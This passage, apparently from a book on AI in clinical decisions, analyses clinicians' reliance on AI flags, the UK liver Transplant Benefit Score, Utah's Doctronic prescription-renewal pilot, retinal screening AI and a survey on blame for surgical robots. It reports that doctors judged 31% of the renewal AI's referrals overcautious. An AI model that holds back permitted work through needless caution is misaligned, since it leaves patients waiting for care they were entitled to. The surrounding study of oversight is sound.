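Having the surgeon approve every case works best with the second surgeon and worst with the first. Flagging helps the first surgeon because 30% of the flagged decisions are wrong, which lowers the ratio she has to beat from 19 to 2.3. It also gives her ten times as long for each case. But nobody reviews the other 900 cases, so the 20 errors among them go uncaught.

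Flagging can also lead clinicians to miss necessary treatments, as Jabbour and colleagues found in the other half of their experiment. Instead of showing its wrong predictions, the AI displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. Clinicians who saw this message were 55% accurate, compared with 50% for those who saw the wrong predictions and 62% for those working alone. They no longer gave more unnecessary treatments than they did alone, but they missed 42% of necessary ones, compared with 31% alone. Some may have taken the lack of a prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the disease, although everyone had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this.

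The referral rule worked out earlier assumes that a surgeon judges a referred case as well as she would have without the machine. This result suggests that she may judge it less well, and may be too ready to leave a referred patient untreated. Clinicians who had used decision support before showed little of this effect, so practice might reduce it, but they also differed from the others in age and training. Real flagging would also be less reliable, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no hospital could do.

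An audit can't undo an operation, but it can protect later patients by revealing a pattern of mistakes. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. A rare flaw takes time to find, however. If, among 1,000 patients, a program wrongly selects 5 who share an unusual condition, an auditor who checks a random tenth of the cases has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing none of them. An audit can do more for patients whom the machine wrongly refused, because a surgeon can still offer the operation if the audit takes place within days. After a year, the tumour may have grown too far.

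Preventing an unnecessary operation requires someone to review the decision before the first incision, and reviewing only flagged cases misses the machine's high-confidence errors. The safest arrangement is probably for a surgeon to examine every patient the machine selects for surgery and to record her own judgment before she sees the machine's. This adds less work than it seems to, because the operating surgeon should meet the patient anyway. The machine's decisions to refuse surgery could take effect without approval, with a prompt audit and a right to see a surgeon. The machine would then act alone only when it turned patients away, which is the use of AI that the Melbourne knee patients most clearly opposed.

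## The liver transplant score that ranks patients for surgery

Since March 2018, a UK algorithm called the Transplant Benefit Score has determined which adult gets the first offer of many donated livers. A surgeon can decline the liver for the top-ranked patient, but nobody reviews the decision to pass over lower-ranked patients.

The score is a statistical model, not a learning system. Statisticians fitted its equations to past patients' records, and the equations change only when statisticians refit them. The score is still relevant to autonomous surgical decisions because it turns predictions into a choice of who has a dangerous operation. Its designers also had to decide in advance what would count as a benefit, as would the designers of a more sophisticated model.

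The score ranks only patients whom doctors have already put on the waiting list. According to the British Liver Trust, a charity, doctors first check that a transplant is the patient's best treatment and that she is more likely to live at least five years with one than without. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, counted 781 people on the list at the end of March 2025. There aren't enough livers for all of them, so a patient who never reaches the top of a ranking may die without an operation that her doctors agreed she needed.

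### How the ranking works

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the procedure. Livers from donors who have died of brain injury go first to super-urgent patients and a few other priority groups. For most of the remaining livers, software picks one of two lists at random. It has a 90% chance of picking the list of patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, whom it ranks by the score. Otherwise, it picks the list of patients with other conditions, called variant syndromes, whom it ranks by waiting time.

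On the main list, the software considers everyone whose weight is within 20 kg of the donor's. It uses up to 16 facts about each patient, including her age, type of liver disease, blood results and need for kidney support. Four of these, such as the size and number of tumours, apply only to patients with liver cancer. The software also uses facts about the donor, including age, diabetes and cause of death. From these it predicts how long the patient would live with and without the liver, and subtracts one from the other:

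Score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Both predictions cover only the next five years. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Because the score also depends on the donor, the same patient may be first for one liver and tenth for the next.

This formula is a compromise between two goals that the British Liver Trust calls need and utility. Ranking by need would put the sickest patients first, including some who would not live long after the operation. Ranking by utility would favour the patients expected to survive longest after a transplant, even if they could safely wait. In 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant set up a working group to find the system with the fewest deaths on the list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The group chose to rank patients by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*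 reports that in a simulation, this reduced deaths on the list and maximised years of life across the population.

### Two patients and a five-year limit

In an invented example, a liver matches two women, aged 28 and 62. Each woman's yearly risk of death stays constant over time and is lower with the transplant than without it.

| | Aged 28 | Aged 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival without a transplant | 6 years | 2.5 years |
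| Average survival with this liver | 35 years | 12 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 29 years | 9.5 years |
| Expected years alive in the next five, without a transplant | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Expected years alive in the next five, with this liver | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| Score | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The older woman gets the liver, although the younger one would gain three times as many years from it, because the score counts only the next five years and leaves out the decades the younger woman would gain after that. She can expect to live 3.4 of those five years without a transplant, so even a liver that guaranteed her survival for all five would add only 1.6 years, less than the older woman's 1.9.

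The limit would have to rise to about 13 years for her to move ahead of the older woman. With a ten-year limit, she would score 3.8 and the older woman 4.3.

There is a reasonable case for giving the liver to the older woman. She will probably die soon without it, while the younger woman may live long enough to get another one. The score does not count the chance of a later transplant, because it compares having this liver with never having a transplant. But if older patients keep outranking the younger woman, she may have to become much sicker before she gets a liver.

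The difference between real age groups is smaller than in this example. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared patients who had transplants with patients who did not. The average gain in survival was 4.9 years for those aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49 and 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69. This method also counts survival only up to a time limit, though one longer than five years, so it probably understates the gain for the youngest patients.

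### Deaths on the waiting list

Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) found in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplantation did not worsen. The team included NHS Blood and Transplant's own statisticians, so the evaluation was not independent.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* gives later counts. The table combines them by the year adults joined the list for a non-emergency transplant.

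| Joined the list | Transplanted within a year | Still on the list after a year | Died or became too ill within a year | Died or became too ill within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–17, before the scheme | 67% | 17% | 11% | 13% |
| 2018–20 | 72% | 17% | 7% | 9% |
| 2020–21, during the pandemic | 61% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021–24 | 60% | 26% | 9% | 12% |

The two-year column leaves out patients who joined too late for a full count in the first and last rows.

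In the last row, patients who joined after 2021 were less likely to get a liver within a year than patients before the scheme, but they were also less likely to die or become too ill for a transplant. This is what one would expect if more of the available livers were going to the patients in most danger. After two years, however, the gap had narrowed to about one percentage point, which could be due to chance. The scheme may only have delayed some of the deaths it seemed to prevent.

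These figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the score. In 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant also replaced a largely regional system for these livers with a national one, which might have saved lives under almost any sensible ranking. Care for people with liver disease may also have changed. One-year survival after transplantation has not changed significantly, which suggests that the scheme didn't reduce deaths on the list by giving livers to patients who then died soon after surgery.

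### Younger patients and patients with liver cancer

A score can improve outcomes on average and still leave one group worse off. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups quote a 2024 modelling study by Attia and colleagues, which found that older patients too well to qualify for the UK list could have a higher predicted benefit under the score than many severely ill younger patients.

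This criticism is more serious than the invented example, in which the older woman was also sicker. In the model, older age increases the predicted benefit of a transplant. The five-year limit helps explain this, since age can greatly raise a patient's risk of dying on the waiting list while only slightly reducing her expected survival over the first five years after a transplant.

After the scheme began, livers shifted from younger to older patients, and death rates on the waiting list became more equal across age groups. Part of the shift may have corrected an earlier disadvantage for older people, but that wouldn't justify ranking a fairly healthy 65-year-old above a 30-year-old who was close to death.

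The patient groups also mention an unintended consequence of the algorithm for patients with liver cancer. They understood that NHS Blood and Transplant had adjusted the algorithm to address this, but in April 2025 they were still asking whether the change had worked. They cite a 2023 letter to *The Lancet* in which Attia, Rowe and colleagues called some of the algorithm's output implausible.

One possible weakness of the original equations is that NHS Blood and Transplant based them on only 660 registrations of patients with liver cancer, compared with 3,859 of patients with chronic liver disease. An updated dataset had 1,234 with cancer. But a low rank for a cancer patient isn't necessarily a mistake. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* found that patients with this cancer benefited from a transplant, but that patients without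 it were likely to gain more because their livers were working less well.

More data won't fully solve the problem, because doctors' past choices can distort these records too, as in the earlier example of robust and frail patients. If doctors gave livers first to the patients who were deteriorating fastest, the records of those left on the list would make waiting look safer than it was.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* reports that updating the equations also produced surprising results, which led the organisation's statisticians to examine which year's patients the model used as its baseline. In 2021, the committee responsible agreed to use patients registered in 2013–16 instead of those from the earliest year. The new estimates took effect in October 2022. In May 2023, after a discussion between committees, NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of being a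 hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer, although it had been statistically significant. Even a routine-looking change like this can alter who gets a liver.

In reply to concerns about the scheme, Allen, Taylor and colleagues say that it met its objectives and that NHS Blood and Transplant investigates signs that it may be disadvantaging some patients. Their evidence supports the first claim for the scheme's first two years. But a scheme can meet its objectives and still be unfair to younger patients if the objectives leave out most of what those patients stand to gain.

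### What the surgeon can change

When the software offers a liver to a named patient, her transplant centre has 45 minutes to respond. NHS Blood and Transplant's policy makes the surgeon responsible for accepting or declining the offer. The surgeon must weigh the risks of this liver against the danger of waiting for a better one. Before the final decision, the surgeon looks at the donor's records and the report on the removed organ.

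A surgeon can decline a liver that is unsuitable for the named patient, but can't give it to another patient at the same centre whom the score has ranked too low. The liver goes to the next named patient, who may be at another hospital. A centre can choose the recipient only if it accepts the liver at a later stage, called fast-track.

Surgeons use this veto often. In the scheme's first seven and a half years, excluding the first wave of the pandemic, 4,419 livers went to the main list, and 2,389 of them were transplanted into a patient the software had named. One patient on the waiting list received 34 offers. These figures don't measure how often surgeons disagree with the score, because a surgeon may think the patient should get a liver but reject this one as too fatty or damaged.

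A software fault in 2019 shows the limits of such a veto. On 11 September, an untested change to the liver scheme was accidentally released with updates to the kidney and pancreas schemes. It altered how many patients appeared in the rankings, and NHS Blood and Transplant removed it eight days later. Surgeons can veto only the offers they receive, and they would have had little reason to notice that one was missing.

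Surgeons have much more freedom with livers from donors who died when their hearts stopped, because the centre that receives the offer chooses the patient. These make up about half of donor livers. PSC Support's *NLOS* calls this arrangement a lifeline for some people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that often begins in early adulthood, because doctors can use it to help patients whom the score disadvantages. But these livers are roughly twice as likely to fail, so a younger patient may have to accept a riskier liver to benefit from a doctor's judgement.

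### What patients can learn and challenge

NHS Blood and Transplant publishes the facts that go into the score, but the seven patient groups say that the weight of each one isn't clear. Even basic information about whether waiting time counts has been confusing. In 2018, PSC Support told patients that it did. The British Liver Trust now says that in most cases it doesn't, because research suggests that using it wouldn't serve need, utility or benefit.

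A patient can refuse a liver that her surgeon wants to accept, but it is harder for her to challenge her place in the ranking. PSC Support says that people facing long waits are anxious and frustrated because they can't understand or question their priority. A patient would need to see how each fact affects her score to notice an error in her record or argue that the model doesn't fit her case.

Before the scheme began, NHS Blood and Transplant discussed its principles at annual meetings with patient groups. Consultation for the 2025 review was much wider. The British Liver Trust asked transplant recipients, people on the waiting list and their families to read the arguments for need, utility and benefit and then complete a survey. The seven groups' joint statement collected 103 signatures in a week. PSC Support reports that NHS Blood and Transplant presented its draft recommendations at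 two online meetings in September, one for charities and one for patients, families, donor families and the public.

The survival equations leave out quality of life, which patients raised in the joint statement. One, who had a transplant at 27, described having planned to end their life after a couple of years on the list. Another had such severe itching that sleep was almost impossible. The groups asked for quality of life to count, while acknowledging that it is hard to compare across diseases.

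According to PSC Support's reply of 29 September 2025, the draft review recommended a calculation based on need that includes quality of life and other clinical measures. It also recommended no longer using age as an unadjusted factor, giving patients a way to appeal, and providing a tool for people to calculate their scores. PSC Support welcomed these proposals but complained that some changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened.

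The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the work of implementing it. Rowe co-wrote the papers critical of the score, so at least one of the people redesigning the scheme knows its weaknesses well. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still used the Transplant Benefit Score.

Ranking patients by need instead of benefit won't automatically help younger patients. In the invented example, the 62-year-old would still come first, because she would die sooner without a transplant. How younger patients fare depends on how much weight the new calculation gives to symptoms and other measures of need.

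### The time limit as a value judgement

The patient groups say the score stops at five years because longer-term data were lacking when the scheme began. That is a good reason to be cautious about predicting whether someone will be alive in 20 years, but not to give the later years no weight. The designers could have used a rough estimate of later survival, or given younger patients some extra priority to make up for what the model couldn't predict.

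Counting every future year would be a value judgement too. It would push many older patients down the list, and some people think a 62-year-old has as strong a claim to her next five years as a 28-year-old does. Statisticians can calculate who would gain or lose under each limit, but they can't work out from survival data which limit is fair.

The same choice affects a treatment threshold, because the benefit of an operation depends on how far ahead one looks. In the earlier aneurysm example, surgery was worthwhile if the risk of rupture without it was above 5%. Suppose a patient's risk is 0.5% a year. Over five years the risk is about 2.5%, so a program with a five-year limit would advise against surgery. Over 30 years it is about 14%, so a program with a 30-year limit would recommend surgery. The longer limit makes more sense for a healthy 35-year-old, and the shorter one for an 85-year-old.

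## Systems built to decide without a clinician

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval, but Tanner reported on 4 November 2026 that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every request. An older system, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease, has worked without a doctor's approval since US regulators authorised it in 2018. Neither task is much like choosing patients for surgery, but some of the safeguards would apply to that too.

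### The agreement in Utah

A refill is a further supply of a drug that a prescriber has already authorised, while a renewal is a new authorisation, which generally has to come from a licensed prescriber. A Utah state office can temporarily suspend state rules so that companies can test AI products. It made such an arrangement with Doctronic, which offers an AI health chatbot and video visits with doctors.

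In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state agreed that for 12 months it would not enforce certain licensing laws against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions by AI, as long as the company followed its safety plan. The parties signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, although it is titled a draft.

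Under the plan, a patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription database. It then asks what the drug is for and whether it is working, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and blood tests. If the answers fit the guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. If they don't, it passes her to a doctor. The software can't start a new drug or change a dose. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a doctor.

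The system covers about 190 drugs, mostly common ones for conditions such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* also reports that pain management drugs are excluded, but the list in the agreement includes the painkillers ibuprofen and naproxen.

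The exclusion for laboratory monitoring is also less strict than it sounds. In the same memorandum, the office proposed requiring recent blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a drug for high blood pressure, or on any of three drugs that prevent blood clots, including rivaroxaban, the drug in the earlier threshold example. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. The state has since removed it, along with the headache drug butalbital.

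### When the doctors step back

The agreement reduces supervision in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal after the system has issued it. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state later made the first stage longer. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to the second stage separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only if the office approves. The agreement lists at least nine classes of drugs. If those classes are the groups, doctors would have to review at least 2,250 renewals before the system could renew all its drugs without prior approval.

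The change makes sense, because a system that renews birth control pills safely may not be as good with drugs that cause bleeding. But a problem with one drug can still go unnoticed within a group. If 240 of the 250 cardiovascular renewals were for common statins and blood pressure tablets, the doctors would have seen only ten renewals for all the other drugs in the group. And even if none of the 250 renewals caused serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be about 1.2%, as calculated earlier.

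The agreement lists the measures Doctronic must report, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no minimum for any of them. The office can therefore decide what counts as good enough after seeing the results.

It is also unclear how long the pilot will last. Its first term ended in October 2026, and the office says any continuation requires a decision. Tanner's November report describes the pilot as still in its first stage, so it apparently continued, though only as decision support.

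### The first five months

Utah published results for the first five months in May 2026. As TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports them, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to a doctor, who considered this overcautious 31% of the time. Combining these percentages gives the following results for every 100 requests:

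| What the AI did | What the reviewing doctor thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Agreed | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | Thought it overcautious | 9 |

According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and the sample was small. The reviewers may have been honest, but their employer needed good results to move to the next stage.

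Fierce Healthcare also gives a more favorable figure of 97%, the share of recommended renewals that at least one doctor thought appropriate. A second doctor reviewed the case when the first wanted more information. This procedure can only raise the AI's score, because cases the first doctor approved apparently didn't get a second review.

Suppose a second doctor, as strict as the first, had also reviewed every recommendation. Of 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first doctor would question nine, and the second would also question three of those. The second would question another six that the first had approved. At least one doctor would then approve 97 renewals, but both would approve only 85, so how well the AI appears to perform depends on which figure the state uses.

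In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, officials say that the reviewing doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. If so, some of the 9% reflects differences between doctors more than mistakes by the AI.

The office welcomed the system's excess caution and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more renewals. That would save some patients a wait, but the system would then approve cases that the tested version had passed to a doctor. The earlier reviews would provide little evidence of how safely it handled those cases, so they should have a new period of full review.

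### Why agreement is not a patient outcome

The reviewers used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether renewal was appropriate. If that information was wrong or incomplete, the AI and the doctor could agree on a harmful renewal.

For example, a man might take metformin for diabetes without knowing that a blood test last month showed his kidneys were failing, which can make the drug dangerous. He tells the AI that nothing has changed. The AI recommends renewing the prescription, the doctor reads his answers and agrees, and the case counts as a success.

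Access to the man's medical record could prevent this mistake. The office considered requiring this access but decided against it in the May memorandum. It recommended that Doctronic ask patients for access to their records, or offer a free video visit, and let them refuse both. One reason was that a strict requirement might exclude the people the pilot was supposed to help, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider. The office also noted that doctors often approve renewals with little review, and that Utah pharmacists can give some emergency refills without contacting the prescriber.

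These are fair points about what the AI would replace. But the office conceded that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. Unlike the software, a local pharmacist may also know the patient.

The American College of Physicians told the licensing board that agreement rates alone don't establish that the system is safe to use independently. To find out, researchers would have to follow patients and count bleeds, hospital admissions and deaths. They would also need a comparison group, because some people who can't get an appointment run out of their blood pressure tablets, and an imperfect renewal may be better for them than none. Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that failure to take prescribed drugs contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, but the pilot hasn't yet shown that AI renewals would prevent any of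 them.

After about three months, the state said on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the cases where its doctors and the AI disagreed, and the highest rating was "minor-to-moderate risk". This is reassuring about obvious disasters, but a doctor was checking every renewal, and a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may not connect the decline with a prescription. The state also said it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits.

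An independent evaluation has begun, but neither the slides nor Fierce Healthcare's report gives any findings from it. Separately, outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

### The licensing board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter of 20 April, which 11 of its 14 members signed. They wrote that every renewal requires a clinical decision, because the dose may need to change or a new drug may interact with the old one. Without reassessment, a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also objected that the state had told them about the agreement only after the system was in use.

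Officials refused the next day. They replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and changed it substantially. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory.

The reply is convincing about the stage the pilot had reached, but it doesn't answer the board's objection to the later stages, which are the purpose of the pilot. Consulting some doctors in private also doesn't replace consulting the body that licenses them. However, the board compared the AI with a doctor who carefully reassesses the patient at each renewal, and many patients don't get that from a doctor either. As with surgery, the judgment of the AI depends partly on which doctor it is compared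 with.

Alan Smith, who heads the licensing board but was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that members had in effect been told they had no say. According to the same report, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees the programme. The state has since formed a working group with the licensing board and asked for its help in evaluating about 40 new proposals.

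### Liability terms and a widening scope

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, criticised the pilot in *JAMA Health Forum* in March 2026. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) summarises her objections. Before launch, there was little evidence of how well the system worked, and the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for the system. Patients might also miss a useful appointment, because doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring people in for other checks.

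Her point about evidence is strong. Doctronic's main study before launch covered 500 urgent-care video visits, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Both founders co-wrote it. Urgent care is also a different task from renewing long-term drugs, and the study again measured agreement, not patient outcomes.

The state has since acted on some of the criticism by publishing results and starting the evaluation. The office found that, under Doctronic's terms, the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and damages were capped at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but they could recover little if a court enforced the cap. In May, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals.

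Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor. Utah now requires companies in its programme to have insurance that explicitly covers AI or to set aside their own funds for claims, and bars them from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Mello says that the courts haven't yet worked out who is liable in such cases, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

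She also warned of scope creep, in which people accept AI for a small task and soon find it doing much larger ones. This has partly happened in Utah. The state has approved two more companies, Legion Health and August AI, to renew prescriptions. Another, Nolla Health, is allowed to use AI to diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. Doctronic's agreement ruled out new prescriptions, so within about a year Utah went from letting AI continue treatment to letting AI start it.

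Utah set stricter conditions for this larger task. At first, two independent doctors must approve each new prescription. The company can apply to have doctors review prescriptions afterward instead, but only when doctors and the AI agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and the system has never missed a reason to stop. Doctronic's renewals would miss the 95% threshold if only the first doctor's opinion counted (91%) but meet it if either doctor's approval were enough (97%), so the standard needs to define agreement.

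Mello now appears on the state's list of healthcare AI advisers, along with several doctors.

### The retinal screening system

LumineticsCore, first sold as IDx-DR, screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another screening in a year, and no doctor has to read the photographs first. *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs* treats LumineticsCore's US authorisation as a precedent for other specialties, along with the European approval of ChestLink, which writes reports on chest X-rays it classifies as normal.

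The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, and its designers set minimum standards before they saw the results. The system had to detect at least 85% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly clear at least 82.5% of those without it. In 2018, Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company, and his colleagues reported rates of 87.2% and 90.7%.

The detection rate was only just above the required minimum, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could have been below that minimum. If 200 of 1,000 patients had the disease, a system with the reported accuracy would miss about 26 of them and refer about 74 people who didn't have it.

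This was still a better test than Utah's first five months. Experts at a separate centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, so they could catch mistakes that were not visible in the photographs the software used. In Utah, the doctors judged the AI from information the AI itself had collected. The trial could also have failed, because a detection rate of 80% would have fallen short of a target known in advance.

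The maker, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the system's errors when clinics use it as intended, and it carries malpractice insurance. This position is clearer than Doctronic's original terms, though a company risks less by accepting liability for a referral than for an operation.

Later evidence suggests that the system can reach people who would otherwise miss their screening. In a randomised trial that Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, all the young people who were offered the AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye specialist. The trial didn't measure how much eyesight the extra screening saved.

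### How a decision to operate differs

The retinal system decides who should see a specialist, and Doctronic's system would decide who continues a drug. A program that chose patients for surgery would have a harder task in four ways.

| | Retinal screening | Prescription renewal | Decision to operate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undoing a mistake | A specialist can correct a needless referral, but sight lost after a missed case may not return | A doctor can cancel the renewal, but not a bleed it has caused | Nobody can undo the operation, though a surgeon can sometimes reverse a refusal |
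| Discovering a mistake | Experts can examine the same eye straight away | Some side effects appear in weeks, others in years | Surgical deaths appear quickly, deaths after a refusal may take years |
| Number of similar cases | Very large, with one question and one type of image | Very large, but spread over about 190 drugs | Often small, and patients vary more |
| Patient's values | Don't affect whether she has the disease | Mattered when she chose the drug, and may have changed | Can determine the right choice |

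Researchers can count the retinal system's errors because an eye either has the disease or doesn't. The retinal trial's 85% standard has no direct equivalent for surgery, because nobody can see how a patient would have done if the other choice had been made.

Small patient numbers make the problem worse. As calculated earlier, it takes about 3,000 cases without serious harm to show that the rate of such harm is below 1 in 1,000. A hospital that decided on surgery for 200 brain tumour patients a year would need 15 years to collect that many, even if none were seriously harmed. By then, the developers would probably have replaced the program several times. Pooling cases from many hospitals would help, but only if their patients and surgeons were similar enough.

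A renewal also starts from a choice the patient and a doctor have already made, so the AI in Utah only has to detect a reason to stop. The woman with the probable glioblastoma has no earlier decision to continue, and she may not yet know whether she cares more about her speech or about living longer.

High stakes alone don't rule out testing an autonomous system. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* describes an earlier trial of an AI agent that prescribed a drug to patients having blood stem cell transplants. The drug was meant to prevent severe graft-versus-host disease, in which the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body. The researchers say that doctors and patients can be receptive to autonomous prescribing in that setting, but that it needs testing elsewhere. Prescribing this drug is far more dangerous than renewing a statin, but the patients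 had already chosen the transplant, and everyone agreed on what the drug was supposed to prevent.

### Safeguards that would carry over

Setting the standard before the trial would work for surgery, provided it was based on patients' outcomes. For example, a hospital could require that, in a randomised comparison, patients selected by the program do at least as well after two years as those selected by surgeons. It would also have to set a limit on deaths among patients the program turned away.

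Utah's rule that each group of drugs must qualify separately could also be applied to surgical conditions. A program that made good decisions about gallbladder surgery would still have to qualify separately for brain tumours. Within each condition, the hospital could exclude patients who were unstable, as Utah does in its pilots, or unlike those in the trial. It could also let any patient ask for a surgeon without giving a reason.

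Utah requires companies in its acne and physiotherapy pilots to report any severe adverse event within 24 hours. A report pauses the system's independent decisions and returns every case to human review. A hospital could copy this rule for a program that decides who gets surgery, but it would need a different trigger. Surgery harms some patients even when the decision to operate was right, so pausing the program after every death could stop it constantly. The rule would also miss deaths at home among patients who were wrongly refused surgery. Comparing deaths among both treated and refused patients with the number expected would be fairer and would miss fewer deaths.

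Pharmacists provide another check in Utah, since they see every renewal before the patient gets the drug. The nearest equivalents in surgery are the anaesthetist and the operating surgeon, who both meet the patient. They could stop an unsuitable operation, but they would not catch a wrong refusal, because they would never meet the patients the program had refused.

Utah's second stage, in which doctors review each decision after it takes effect, would work in surgery only for decisions to refuse an operation, because a later review can't undo one that has been performed. With a bad prescription renewal, a doctor who finds the mistake the next day can call the patient and the pharmacy before the patient has taken most of the tablets.

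Under its own policy, the state is likewise less willing to test a system the more harm a wrong answer could do and the harder that harm would be to undo. It has kept emergency care and unstable patients out of its pilots for these reasons, though it says no exclusion is permanent.

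## Who is blamed and who is liable when a decision harms a patient

People disagree about whom to blame when an autonomous surgical machine harms a patient. The law may not settle the question for the patient's family either, because the surgeon, the hospital and the manufacturer can each have a good defence. California forbids AI to make such decisions alone, while a model bill written for US states would license companies to let AI make them.

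### Blame in five invented cases

The iRobotSurgeon survey ran throughout 2020 and collected answers from 2,191 people in 78 countries. Respondents read five invented cases in which a patient came to harm. They chose the party most responsible: the surgeon, the robot's manufacturer, the hospital or someone else. *Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* gives these results:

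| Case | What went wrong | Most often blamed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery through a remote-controlled robot | The surgeon could not stop the bleeding from a cut vessel | Surgeon | 67.6% |
| Surgery with a robotic telescope | The telescope gave the surgeon wrong information about a blood vessel | Manufacturer | 69.6% |
| Spinal screws | The robot misplaced a screw although the surgeon had programmed it correctly | Manufacturer | 63.4% |
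| Hip replacement by a robot | The operation went as planned, but the patient had worse pain | Surgeon | 45.6% |
| Pancreatic cancer surgery by a robot | The robot could not manage a complication | Manufacturer | 36.7% |

Opinion was most divided about the cancer case, in which the robot had the most autonomy. In that case, 36.7% blamed the manufacturer, 33.4% the surgeon and 23.3% the hospital. The paper's totals imply that about 22% chose "someone else" in the hip case, far more than in the cancer case. Many people who chose that answer in the survey wrote that nobody was responsible, which is a reasonable view of an operation that went to plan but didn't help the patient.

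The paper's cases only partly support its conclusion that people blame surgeons less as robots take over more of the decisions, because the cases also differ in what went wrong. The surgeon made every decision in the telescope case, yet most people blamed the manufacturer, presumably because the telescope had malfunctioned. The robot did more in the hip case than in the spinal case, but a larger share of respondents blamed the surgeon (46% compared with about 24%). Respondents seem to have blamed whoever had made a visible mistake. To isolate the effect of autonomy, researchers would have to keep the mistake the same and change only who made the decision.

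A third of respondents blamed the surgeon in the cancer case, where a surgeon had referred the patient to the robot. Some may have thought the referral was the mistake, and others may have assumed that a surgeon should have been there to step in. The paper also treats this group as blaming someone who had decided nothing, despite the referral. Respondents could pick only one party, so someone who thought the surgeon 40% responsible and the other two 30% each would count as blaming the surgeon.

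The researchers recruited participants through their collaborators' social networks and on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where they paid each person $1, so the percentages don't represent any country's population. Still, the disagreement about the cancer case suggests that whichever party a hospital names as responsible for an autonomous system, many patients may think it's the wrong one.

### The nearest human

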